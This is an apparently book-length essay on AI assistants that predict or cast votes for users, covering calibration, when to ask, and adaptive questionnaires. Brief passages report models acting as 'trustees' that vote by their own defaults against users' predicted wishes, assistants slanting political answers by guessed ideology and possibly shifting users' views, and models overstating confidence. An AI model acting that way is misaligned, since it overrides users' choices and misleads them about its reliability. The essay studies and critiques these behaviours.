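So far, a wrong prediction has meant one that differs from the person's own answer. But an assistant could disagree with its user on purpose, because it judges another vote would serve them better. Political theorists call a representative a delegate if they vote as their constituents would, and a trustee if they follow their own judgement.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using synthetic voters. GPT-4o wrote 100 biographies of imaginary Americans, and four models predicted how each would vote on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage. The models then took the trustee's role. In one version, they scored how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for the person in each of the next six five-year periods. The scores were combined as

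*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅

*u*₀ is the score for the first five years, *u*₁ the score for the next five, and so on. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the first period and 70 in each later one, while a no vote scores 60 in every period. With *α* = 0.2, no wins by about 75 to 57. With *α* = 1, yes wins by 390 to 360.

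Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its default position without describing any voter. Claude Sonnet's answers matched its default 57% of the time when it predicted votes on contested policies and 72% of the time when it judged voters' long-term interests. The share also rose for Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, by 11 to 20 percentage points. These are average changes, and they varied widely between groups. Newer models have since replaced all four.

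| Synthetic voters | Matched the default when predicting the vote | Matched the default when judging long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The voters were fictional, so no real person could confirm whether the predicted votes were right or whether the trustee's votes served their interests. Models exaggerate party differences, so the predictions for Democrats and Republicans may also be further apart than real votes would be. But the results do show that a model's political leanings can affect its answer when it is asked what is good for someone. A model may therefore misread Republicans in two ways. It may exaggerate their views when predicting their votes, and it may treat them as if they ought to share its own leanings when judging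 their interests.

The case for a trustee is that people often vote without having studied a measure, and may regret the result. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food, the models' answers usually moved closer to the expert view when they judged long-term interests. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit. But the models' default answers matched the expert view on every one of these subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the models were following expert opinion or returning to their defaults. Testing that would require subjects on which the defaults and the experts disagree.

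The case for a delegate is that users have a right to make their own choices, even ones that others think foolish. A delegate is also easier to hold to account, since its user can say whether it predicted their vote correctly. If a trustee casts a vote its user dislikes, its defenders can always claim that the vote was wiser than the user's own choice. And if millions of people relied on trustees built on the same model, that model's defaults could sway an election.

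An assistant that only gives advice can tell its user how they would probably vote and, separately, why they might reconsider. An assistant that votes for the user has to choose which judgement to act on, and I think following the prediction is the safer default unless the user has explicitly asked for something else.

### Old records

A prediction can also fail because a once accurate record is out of date. Suppose support for a policy rises from 40% to 60% over ten years, and everyone who changed their mind came to support it. Every old yes in an assistant's records is still correct, but a third of the old noes are now wrong. An assistant with data on the trend could rely more on the yes answers, but it still couldn't identify which opponents had changed their minds.

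Converse's interviews showed that old answers aren't always much worse than recent ones. Kim and Lee also predicted answers for years after those in the training data almost as well as for years between them. But the GSS interviewed different people each time, and the method used other answers from the same interview. The result therefore shows that the links between opinions last, but it doesn't show whether an individual's opinions do.

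Events can change what people think of when an issue comes up. Before 2020, an American's remark about vaccines was probably about childhood diseases. A question about vaccines today may make the same person think of mandates and federal agencies. Changes in someone's own life can matter as much. A tenant who supported every housing bond may oppose the next one after buying a house and receiving a property tax bill. An assistant relying on a stored note that the user "supports housing bonds" would miss this change, and if the note had no date, the assistant couldn't tell from it that the evidence was old.

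### Can a wrong guess make itself come true?

Some changes in a user's views might come from the assistant. Suppose it guesses that a user is conservative and slants its answers accordingly. The user's views shift to the right, and the assistant treats their next conservative remark as confirmation of its guess. If this happened often, the assistant would appear to become more accurate while partly creating the opinions it was supposed to infer.

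There is good evidence that assistants slant their answers. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found a slant with invented users, and the Princeton audit found a small one in real people's accounts. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a political label alone shifted some models' commentary, even when the user hadn't expressed an opinion.

Evidence that this would change people's minds is less direct. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people encountered a model that took a liberal or conservative position. They were about six percentage points less likely to move towards the model's side when it argued against their own party. An assistant that wrongly assumes a dissenter follows the party line would therefore push them towards their party's position, the direction in which people seem easiest to move. But the models in the experiment openly advocated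 a position, and it is unknown whether months of slightly slanted answers would have a similar effect.

No experiment described here has followed the whole loop, in which an assistant's guess changes a person's opinion and that change makes the assistant more confident, so the loop remains a conjecture. Rising agreement between an assistant and its user wouldn't prove it, because a good assistant should learn more about its user over time, and people may accept a wrong guess without changing their views, as the choice blindness experiments suggest. Researchers could test for the loop by randomly assigning people to an assistant that tailors its political answers or to one that doesn't, and recording both assistants' guesses at the start. After several months, a separate survey could show whether the first group had moved closer to those guesses than the second.

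## Can the assistant tell when it does not know?

An assistant that often misreads its user could still be useful if it could tell which of its predictions were doubtful. Schneier and Sanders rely on this ability in their rule for when the assistant should ask, as does Buterin in his. Habermolt's agents already judge whether they have enough notes to write an opinion. None of these designs works if the assistant is equally confident in its right and wrong predictions.

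### Calibration and coverage

An assistant is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers itself instead of referring them to the person. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses coverage and the error on decided cases to describe any predictor that may decline to decide.

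Suppose a well-calibrated assistant predicts a person's votes on 100 ballot questions, 20 at each of five confidence levels: 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. It gets 19, 17, 15, 13 and 11 right, respectively. Its designer can choose how confident it must be to vote without asking.

| Minimum confidence to vote without asking | Coverage | Accuracy on the questions it answers | Wrong votes |
|---|---|---|---|
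| 55% (it never asks) | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| 65% | 80% | 80% | 16 |
| 75% | 60% | 85% | 9 |
| 85% | 40% | 90% | 4 |
| 95% | 20% | 95% | 1 |

A threshold of 85% reduces the wrong votes from 25 to 4, but leaves the user to decide 60 questions. The best threshold depends on how much of a burden asking is for the user and how much a wrong vote matters.

A well-calibrated assistant may still be unable to tell which questions to refer. If it reported 75% confidence on all 100 questions and got 75 right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show which answers were more likely to be wrong. An overconfident assistant can be more useful. If it is right 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, and 60% of the time when it reports 90%, a designer who has measured this can set the threshold for referral between 90% and 99%.

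Without such measurements, a confidence threshold can be misleading. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested models that combine the verdicts of AI judges. One uncalibrated model had at least 90% confidence on 87% of the items, but was right on only 77.7% of those.

### Confidence in predictions about individuals

Studies that predict people's opinions often report accuracy without testing confidence. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), which trains a separate model for each person or party, says that real deployments will need confidence estimates but leaves them to future work.

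Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, using models that are all now superseded. They gave each model a profile of a real survey respondent and asked which of two answers that person had chosen. The model also rated its certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings of 80 or more as high confidence.

| Model | Predictions with high confidence | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
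|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,366 of 3,006 | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2,890 of 2,992 | 57% | 58% |
| Command R+ | 2 of 3,015 | 100% | 62% |

GPT-4's confidence helped predict whether its answers were correct, but an assistant that relied on it would have had to ask the person about 84% of the questions. With the same confidence threshold, GPT-3.5 would rarely have asked, because it was confident about nearly everything, and its confidence did not help predict whether it was correct.

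GPT-4 also seemed to become less confident when information was missing. When the profile contained only the person's religion, it made 10 high-confidence predictions instead of 480. But in a second dataset, where people had chosen between two responses, it still made 92 high-confidence predictions from religion alone, compared with 120 from the full profile, and 88% of the 92 were right. Dong and colleagues think one response was often so much better that nearly anyone would have chosen it. The model may therefore be highly confident because the question is easy, even when it has little information about the person.

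People given the same survey profiles were about as accurate as GPT-4. On a sample of 300 predictions, the majority view of three human judges was right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. This suggests that the profiles contained too little information to answer many of the questions.

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tested a rule much like the one an assistant would use. They gave GPT-4o, also superseded, the demographic details and earlier survey answers of 88 crowd workers. It then predicted each person's answers, on a seven-point scale, to 43 more questions about subjects such as immigration, crime and healthcare. The system used the model's answer if the model gave it a probability above 75%, and otherwise asked the person.

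The system answered 51% of the questions itself. Its average error on these was 0.97 points, compared with 1.47 on the questions it referred, so its confidence did help it choose which questions to answer. But its average confidence in its answers, 89%, was too high. The largest possible error was six points, so an average error of 0.97 means that at least 16% of the answers were wrong. If wrong answers were typically two points off, nearly half were wrong. Many of these errors would not reverse a yes/no vote, but a designer still can't treat the model's probabilities as its accuracy.

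Training on the task can largely correct this. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, predicted whether users of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, based on 3 to 72 of their earlier reactions. Without extra training, Ministral 3 8B was right 54% of the time, even though 61% of all reactions were likes. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong.

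Schwager and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the reactions of 3,247 other users. Accuracy rose to 76% on 783 people who were not in the training data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 20 percentage points to 0.6. Researchers calculate this average, called the expected calibration error, by grouping predictions with similar confidence and weighting each group's gap by the group's size. Confidence also became more informative, averaging 78% for right predictions and 66% for wrong ones.

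The untuned 8B model was more accurate than the 3B version but worse calibrated. With longer histories, its accuracy rose while its confidence fell, so an assistant built on it might ask long-standing users about their positions more often, even though it predicted them better. Fine-tuning reversed this.

Another approach builds uncertainty into the model of the user, as the better ideal-point methods do. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user as a range of possible preferences instead of a single point. The method moves its predictions towards 50% when the range is wide, and was better calibrated than a standard preference model in most tests.

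### Doubt that doesn't lead to a question

Developers of commercial assistants often can't see a model's internal probabilities, so they may have to rely on the confidence it states. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated confidence was a useful guide to whether its guesses about party were right. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence is just more generated text, because a model learns how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do.

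Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present and describing the user's home. Another model judged 35% to 49% of each model's claims about the user to be stereotyped or made up. The tasks encouraged invention, so these rates don't apply to political predictions, but the models' reviews of their own claims are relevant. Each model's reviews were usually a fairly good guide to which of its responses contained the most unsupported claims. They were misleading for comparing models, so reporting fewer doubts is not a good reason to choose an assistant. Qwen3-8B classed only 13% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, but the judge's figure for it was 49%, the highest.

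Even a model that can recognise when a user's preference is uncertain may not reflect that uncertainty in its reply. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on simulated conversations in which a user's preference had become uncertain. In 82% of cases, human raters preferred a reply that asked, checked or hedged. When the models chose from four replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time. Only 37% of the replies they wrote themselves were suitable, mostly because the models kept following the old preference.

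Prompts that explained when to ask didn't reliably solve the problem. But when Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use on a particular turn, the models used it 95% of the time. So it may be safer for a separate program, rather than the model writing the reply, to decide when the assistant must ask.

### Confident error

An assistant's most dangerous mistakes are the ones it makes with high confidence, because it won't ask the user first. A strong stereotype can cause such mistakes even when the assistant is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 90% of Republicans oppose a measure, and an assistant knows only that its user is a Republican. If it predicts with 90% confidence that the user opposes the measure, it is perfectly calibrated across all Republicans. But if it asks only when its confidence is below 85%, it will never ask, and it will be wrong about the 10% who support the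 measure.

Fu and colleagues similarly distinguish between predicting a group's position, which can be statistically valid, and applying that prediction to someone without any information from them. Calibration describes a set of predictions, so confidence figures that are right on average across users can still be wrong for one user. If the same people often disagree with their party, the assistant could be far too confident about them year after year.

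Models' tendency to exaggerate group differences makes this worse. In the invented city, 75% of type A voters support the housing bond. A model that overestimates their uniformity might put the figure at 95%. For users correctly identified as type A, it would then predict support with 95% confidence but be right 75% of the time. Stereotypes can also outweigh other evidence. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), models played partisans responding to briefing material. GPT-5.1's answers fitted a stereotype of hostility to the other party, and Gemini's fitted one of favouritism towards the partisan's own party. The study attributes both to stored partisan attitudes that overrode the briefing.

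An assistant can also become too sure of a guess it has stored, as with the "type A voter" note. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 inferred that an invented user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept this in its notes even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The pilot had only two invented users, and the prompt told models to preserve earlier notes, so the pilot can't show how common this is. Labelling each note as stated or inferred, as Sun and colleagues recommend, would at least stop an assistant from treating its own guess as something the user had said.

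An assistant can also be confidently wrong about new kinds of question. If it has learned how often it is right about national issues, its confidence may be far too high on a local bond measure. Evidence from other tasks suggests this is a real risk. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often the items that models recommended existed in a catalogue. Accuracy varied by 60 percentage points between conditions, but average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a program to decide which of a model's answers to show. With this program, the system answered more questions with fewer errors on one set of factual questions, but the study doesn't treat this as evidence of reliable abstention on others. Schwager and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on new people, but only with comments from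 the same website.

### Would users notice?

An experiment with a voting-advice website suggests that users may not notice when an assistant is overconfident. The Swiss site Smartvote recommends candidates based on answers to up to 75 policy questions, and about three-quarters of its users don't finish. In *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications*, Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell users how much their recommendations might still change.

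The program first works out which ideal points fit the answers a user has given so far. It draws many possible ideal points from that range, uses each to predict the remaining answers, and makes a list of recommended candidates from each completed questionnaire. The estimated certainty is the average share of candidates that these lists have in common with the user's current list:

certainty = average of |*R*ₘ ∩ *R*|/*k*

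Here *R* is the current list, *R*ₘ is the list from draw *m*, and *k* is the number of candidates on each. In simulations with data from 1,122 Zurich voters, the estimate was off by an average of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for a progress bar that rises evenly with each question. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that errors may be larger for people with unusual patterns of answers. The estimate measures only whether the list will change, so a user could reach 100% and still dislike every candidate on the list.

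They then recruited 130 people and let them stop whenever they felt they had answered enough questions, after a minimum of 20. Some saw the program's real estimate, and others saw an inflated one. Those who saw the inflated figure stopped after an average of 49 questions, compared with 63 for those who saw the real one. When the inflated-figure group stopped, their screens showed an average certainty of 77%, but the program's real estimate was 58%.

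People who saw the inflated figure didn't rate the display as significantly less accurate, and participants generally said the display hadn't influenced when they stopped. The two groups were small (17 and 22 people), and neither stopped at a significantly different point from the 21 people who saw no certainty figure. Still, the difference between the two displays suggests that an assistant that overstates its confidence could get fewer answers from its user and so have fewer chances to detect its mistakes.

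### A spot check

Schneier and Sanders suggest that a proxy guess and then check with its owner, which offers a way to test an assistant on the one person it serves. As in the test suggested for Habermolt, the assistant should reveal its guess only after the person has answered. The questions should be a random sample of those the assistant would have answered without asking, because checking only the doubtful ones would give little evidence about its unsupervised votes.

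Suppose the assistant gets 17 out of 20 right, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 62% to 97%, so the test is too small to distinguish an excellent assistant from one that is wrong more than a third of the time. Getting 85 out of 100 right would still leave an interval from about 76% to 91%.

A user might instead want good evidence that the assistant is more than 90% accurate. If its accuracy were exactly 90%, the chance of *n* correct guesses in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.052 for 28 guesses and 0.047 for 29, so the assistant would have to answer 29 out of 29 questions correctly to meet the usual 5% threshold. Allowing one mistake raises the number of questions to 46, and allowing two raises it to 61. The user has to fix the number beforehand, since even a mediocre assistant will eventually have a lucky streak if the test continues.

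Good assistants would often fail this test. One with 95% accuracy has only a 23% chance of getting 29 predictions right in a row. If people repeat their answers to a type of question 80% of the time, no assistant can be expected to exceed about 89% accuracy on it, which is below 90%. Someone who votes on ten measures a year would need almost three years to complete the test with real ballots. Practice questions would be quicker, but people may answer them less carefully.

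These calculations assume that the guesses are independent and that future questions resemble the ones checked. Suppose the 17 correct guesses consist of 12 out of 12 on issues that divide the parties and 5 out of 8 on local measures. If the next ballot contains only local measures, the relevant score is 5 out of 8, or 63%, with an interval from about 24% to 91%. Schneier and Sanders note that statistical methods can help detect when a system fails on a new type of ballot question. But until the person has answered some questions of that type, the assistant has no direct evidence of how well it predicts their answers.

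## When should the assistant ask, and what?

Even an assistant with an exact measure of its confidence has to decide how much confidence is enough to act without asking. The threshold depends on how bad a wrong vote would be and how much trouble it is for the user to answer a question.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's prediction is right, *L* the loss from a wrong vote, and *c* the cost to the user of answering a question. *L* and *c* have to be in the same units, such as minutes of the user's time. If the assistant votes without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, and the answer is always right, the only loss is *c*. The assistant should therefore ask when

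(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

In the invented city, the assistant predicted with 72.5% confidence that its user would support the housing bond. Suppose a wrong vote is ten times as bad as having to answer a question, so *L* = 10 and *c* = 1. Voting without asking has an expected loss of 0.275 × 10 = 2.75, while asking has a loss of 1, so the assistant should ask. With these values, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*L*, or 90%.

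People's answers don't always match their settled views. If an answer matches with probability *q* and the assistant votes as it is told, the expected loss from asking is (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*. This is less than (1 − *p*)*L* when

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*

If people repeat their answers 80% of the time and all have the same error rate, *q* is about 0.89. Asking then reduces the expected loss by (0.89 − 0.725) × 10 = 1.65. This is still more than 1, so the assistant should ask, but the confidence threshold for asking falls from 90% to 79%.

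The two probabilities must refer to the same thing. Most studies score predictions against what people said, not against their settled views. If the 72.5% was measured that way, some of the apparent mistakes are cases where the assistant had the settled view right and the person's answer departed from it. Correcting for this raises *p* to about 0.79, and asking then prevents a loss of only 1.02, barely more than the loss it causes. But a user may want the assistant to vote as they would have voted that day. Their answer is then right by definition, and the simpler formula applies.

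The next table shows how the rule changes with the importance of the vote when a question costs 1.

| Loss from a wrong vote | Ask below this confidence if answers are always right | Ask below this confidence if answers are right 89% of the time | What to do at 72.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never ask | Never ask | Vote without asking |
| 5 | 80% | 69% | Ask only if answers are always right |
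| 10 | 90% | 79% | Ask |
| 50 | 98% | 87% | Ask |

Buterin's agents would ask only when they were unsure and the issue mattered. An assistant following the formula would mostly do the same, but it would also ask about a very important vote even when it is 95% sure, provided that the user's answer is reliable enough. The assistant has to find out which votes matter to its user, perhaps by asking once for a ranking of issues. A single vote hardly ever decides a public election, so for most people *L* mainly reflects how much they mind being misrepresented.

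When the assistant's confidence in a prediction is above *q*, the formula implies that the prediction is probably right even if the user contradicts it. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that its user supports a measure, and the user says no. If answers are right 89% of the time, there is still about a 70% chance that the user's settled view is yes. People would not accept an assistant that overruled an explicit instruction on these grounds. But it could reasonably ask why the user opposes the measure, or mention that the answer conflicts with what they have said before.

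The number of questions matters too. The well-calibrated assistant in the previous section faced 100 ballot questions, 20 at each of five confidence levels from 55% to 95%. With *L* = 10, *c* = 1 and perfect answers, it should ask about the 80 where it is less than 90% sure. This cuts the expected number of wrong votes from 25 to 1. But most people would find the eightieth question more annoying than the first.

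Suppose instead that the first question adds a loss of 0.1, the second 0.2, and so on. The assistant should start with the votes it is least sure about. Asking about a vote at 55% confidence prevents an expected loss of 4.5, and asking about one at 65% prevents 3.5. The thirty-fourth question adds a loss of 3.4 and the thirty-fifth adds 3.5, so the assistant should stop after 34. It would still cast about 11 wrong votes.

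### What would the answer change?

The assistant doesn't have to ask how the user would vote. It could ask about something else that helps it predict several votes, or that takes less effort to answer. To compare such questions, it can estimate their value of information, which Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define in roughly this way:

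value of a question = E[max E(*U* | answer)] − max E(*U*)

*U* is how good the outcome is for the user. The last term is the best outcome the assistant can expect with what it already knows. The term before it is the best outcome it can expect after hearing an answer, averaged over the possible answers. The assistant then subtracts a penalty for asking.

In the housing bond example, the user has voted yes on three spending measures. The assistant could ask about a fourth measure of the same kind. If the user says they would have voted no, the chance that they are type A falls from 95% to 84%, and the chance that they support the bond falls to 67%. The assistant would vote yes on the bond whichever answer the user gave, so asking would not improve this decision, even though the answer would reveal something about the user.

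Asking whether the user owns their home could change the vote. Suppose 35% of people with this record own their homes and the rest rent, and that 40% of the owners and 90% of the renters support the bond. The assistant would vote no for an owner and yes for a renter, and its accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 79.5%. With *L* = 10, the answer is worth 0.7.

Asking directly about the bond is worth more, 2.75 if the answer is always right. But the user may have to read a long text before they can answer. If that effort counts as 3 on the same scale, the direct question isn't worth asking. A one-word answer about home ownership might take only 0.2 in effort, and the assistant could also use it for every later measure that affects property taxes.

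Many systems use a simpler approach and ask the question whose answer they can least predict. *A Faster Path to Tailor-Made Voting Advice*, from the University of Zurich, gives an example from Switzerland. Someone who opposes the country's bilateral agreements with the European Union will almost certainly oppose joining it, so there is little point in asking about both. One of the Stanford students did something similar when she told her agent to ask questions she would find hard. This approach works well when the assistant is most uncertain about things that affect the vote, but it can waste questions on things that don't.

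### Adaptive questionnaires

In an adaptive questionnaire, each question depends on the earlier answers. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on Smartvote, the Swiss voting-advice website. Its full questionnaire for the 2019 federal election had 75 questions, and a short version had 31 that Smartvote's staff selected by hand.

*Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein, 2024) describes a program that chooses each question based on the person's answers so far. It uses those answers to estimate the person's position with a two-dimensional ideal-point model. For each remaining question, it calculates how a yes or a no would change its predictions of all the other answers, then asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty. It fills in any unanswered questions with its predictions.

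After 31 adaptive questions, about 24 of the 32 candidates the program recommended (74%) were ones it would also have recommended after all 75 questions. For the fixed short version, the figure was about 13 of 32 (40%). This measure of accuracy doesn't show how well the program predicted a vote, or whether anyone would have been happy with the candidates it recommended.

The adaptive program matched the short version's accuracy after only nine questions. Some of the improvement came from filling in the missing answers, which raised the short version's accuracy to 47% with the same questions. The filled-in answers also have to be combined with the person's real ones. An earlier method that matched people to candidates only by their positions on a political map was 16% accurate even after people had answered every question, because the map's two coordinates lose so much detail.

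A second simulation is closer to what an assistant would do, because it measured how well the program predicted the answers it hadn't asked for. With the short version's 31 questions, the program predicted 80% of the remaining answers correctly. When it could choose both whom to ask and what to ask them, it reached 80% after an average of about five questions per person. After an average of 31, it was close to ten percentage points more accurate than with the short version. Part of this advantage comes from asking the hard questions and predicting the easy ones. This makes the program look better at prediction than it is, but it is also a sensible way for an assistant to decide what to ask and what to predict.

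Both simulations used answers from 290 candidates for parliament instead of ordinary voters, whose answers are probably much less consistent. A later study, *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2025), used real voters' answers from Zurich in 2023. It also addressed a problem that any assistant would have with a new ballot measure, because the program can't choose good questions until it has learned from other people's answers.

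The program started with no data and asked each simulated user 30 questions. For the first users, only 24.8% of the 36 recommended candidates matched the list they would have got from a full questionnaire, rising to about 43% after 1,000 users. Bachmann and colleagues then had GPT-4, now long superseded, fill in the questionnaire 50 times as a member of each of eight parties, and mixed the results to imitate an electorate. A program trained on this synthetic data started at 43.2%, and the version without it took 485 users to catch up.

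Even 43% is far below the 74% from the candidate simulation. The two studies covered different elections and used different statistical models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower one is probably a better guide to how well the method would work for voters.

The success with synthetic data suggests that a language model could give an assistant a useful first guess about a new measure. But GPT-4 had information about the Swiss parties' positions on national issues, whereas often no party will have taken a position on a local bond. Its imaginary party members also agreed with each other more than real candidates of the same party did. With or without synthetic data, the program tended to recommend candidates who were too moderate, although this bias shrank as users answered more questions.

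All these results come from replaying answers that people had already given. Bachmann noted in *Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications in Practice* that it was still unclear whether adaptive questions would help real users. According to the University of Zurich, Smartvote plans to introduce them but has not set a date.

### Which questions come first?

The matrix factorisation method that Zhang, Taylor and colleagues tested on American survey data can also choose the question that would most reduce its uncertainty about a person's factors. In the simplest version, everyone gets the same questions in the same order, because the model assumes that a yes and a no reduce the uncertainty equally. Zhang and colleagues also built a version in which the order depends on a person's earlier answers.

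In simulations with the 2016 survey, asking five chosen questions let the program predict unseen answers as accurately as asking ten random ones, and little more than ten chosen questions matched twenty random ones. Accuracy was measured by the average gap between predicted and actual answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The advantage disappeared once the program had asked about two-thirds of the questions.

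The best opening question was whether to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. Several questions about immigration, abortion and the environment came soon after. In the 2018 survey, the best opening question was whether the Senate should confirm Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court. An assistant can learn a lot about a person's other opinions from these answers, mostly because the answers are closely tied to party.

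The program ranked questions about crime and the economy low, and the questions it chose hardly improved predictions on those subjects. An assistant using this method would quickly learn its user's views on national controversies but might never ask about the subjects it can't infer. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to ask hard-to-predict questions directly if the answers matter, wherever the program ranks them. The same advice suits an assistant, since its user may soon have to vote on one of those subjects.

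### Eight questions instead of 131

The most impressive reduction comes from a system that estimates people's values from their survey answers and uses the estimate to adjust a language model's internal activity (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *VISTA*). They tested it on 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion, immigration and trust. The system chooses the question expected to help most in predicting a set of target answers, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to provide much less information than the first one was.

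VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 available questions and kept 93.5% of the gain from a person's full record. It kept 70% after two questions. A standard adaptive test that places people on a single scale kept at most 42% when it stopped.

The 93.5% is a share of a small improvement. The system's lead of 1.65 percentage points over the standard test was about half of the total gain, so a full record must have improved accuracy by only about three points. If *L* = 10, three extra points of accuracy are worth about 0.3 per vote. If asking each question subtracts 1, eight questions would be worth asking only if the answers were used for about 27 votes or more.

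Xu and colleagues also compared predictions made with and without the person's answers on a larger set of questions. They did this for both the language model (Llama 3 8B) and the statistical model that estimates people's values.

| What made the prediction | Using average values | Using the person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model alone | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, adjusted by the statistical model | 63.3% | 64.9% |

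The adjusted language model was less accurate than the statistical model that used no information about the person. Llama 3 8B is small and outdated, so a current model might make better use of the information. But the statistical model was trained on thousands of other people's answers to the same questions, which an assistant wouldn't have for a new measure.

The system also did less well on a different survey, about medicine, science and risk. It stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions and kept 62.5% of the gain. Its stopping rule doesn't depend on how serious a wrong prediction would be, so it would ask the same number of questions before a minor vote as before an important one.

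### Can language models judge when to ask?

Researchers have recently built language-model assistants that estimate the value of a question before asking it. One of them, REVOIR, first lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*). It then predicts how the user would answer a question under each possibility and how much that answer would improve its response. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting immediately.

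In one test, the assistant had to prepare meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR, using Llama 3.1 70B and examples of other users' preferences, satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, two methods that ask to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy with GPT-5.4-mini, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

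REVOIR asked less often when the simulated users could correct its answer afterwards. This suggests that an assistant that only gives advice can ask fewer questions than one that votes, because the user can object to a recommendation. But this works only if users notice mistakes, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that they often won't.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used only simulated users, but Pranav M R and colleagues tested their system on people. They started with detailed descriptions of images, removed some details, and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning simulated users. In a preregistered study of 76 people, the trained model helped participants match a reference image more closely than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. But the participants had the picture in front of them, while a voter who has never thought about a measure has nothing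 comparable to consult.

Even the latest models can be poor at recognising when a question is unnecessary. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave models 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting without knowing one of a person's preferences. The model should have acted if one choice was acceptable whatever the missing preference was. GPT-6-Astra was right 93% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it should have acted without asking or proposing a change to the request. The same was true of 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors.

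Dey and colleagues found the opposite problem in their simulated conversations, where models kept following an old preference that they should have checked. How often a model asks may therefore depend heavily on the task and the instructions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* also tested pairs of tasks that looked alike, only one of which required intervention. GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right for 77% of the pairs under the original instructions, and for 98% when the instructions spelled out what the response had to contain. This sensitivity to instructions is another reason to have a separate program apply a fixed rule for asking.

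A political assistant has to use probabilities to decide when to ask, so it depends on those probabilities being well calibrated. The benchmark's rule is to act only if the same choice is right in every possible case. An assistant that followed this rule would ask about nearly everything, because almost any voter could conceivably support or oppose almost any measure.

None of these three studies involved political choices. A direct test would have people answer a fixed number of questions and then vote on real measures. Researchers could compare how many votes the assistant predicted wrongly when it chose questions by their value, by its uncertainty, or from a fixed list.

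### What asking costs

People can lose patience with answering questions. According to Bachmann and colleagues, Smartvote offers its short version because some users tire of the full questionnaire and leave it incomplete. Those who continue may stop paying attention. Zhang and colleagues review survey research which found that people are more likely to give identical answers to consecutive questions in a long survey than in a short one. There is also evidence that some people say no to an opening question because they have worked out that a yes leads to more questions. An assistant that follows up only on certain answers could teach its users to avoid those answers.

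Fatigue therefore raises *c* and lowers *q*. In the housing bond example, asking was worthwhile when answers were right 89% of the time. If a tired user's answers are right only 80% of the time, asking reduces the expected loss by (0.80 − 0.725) × 10 = 0.75, which is less than *c*, so it would be better to ask on another day.

The wording and order of questions can also change the answers, as in the Cold War experiment on communist reporters and Low and Duys's example of the social media ban. Adaptive questions make these effects harder to detect, because each user may get different questions in a different order.

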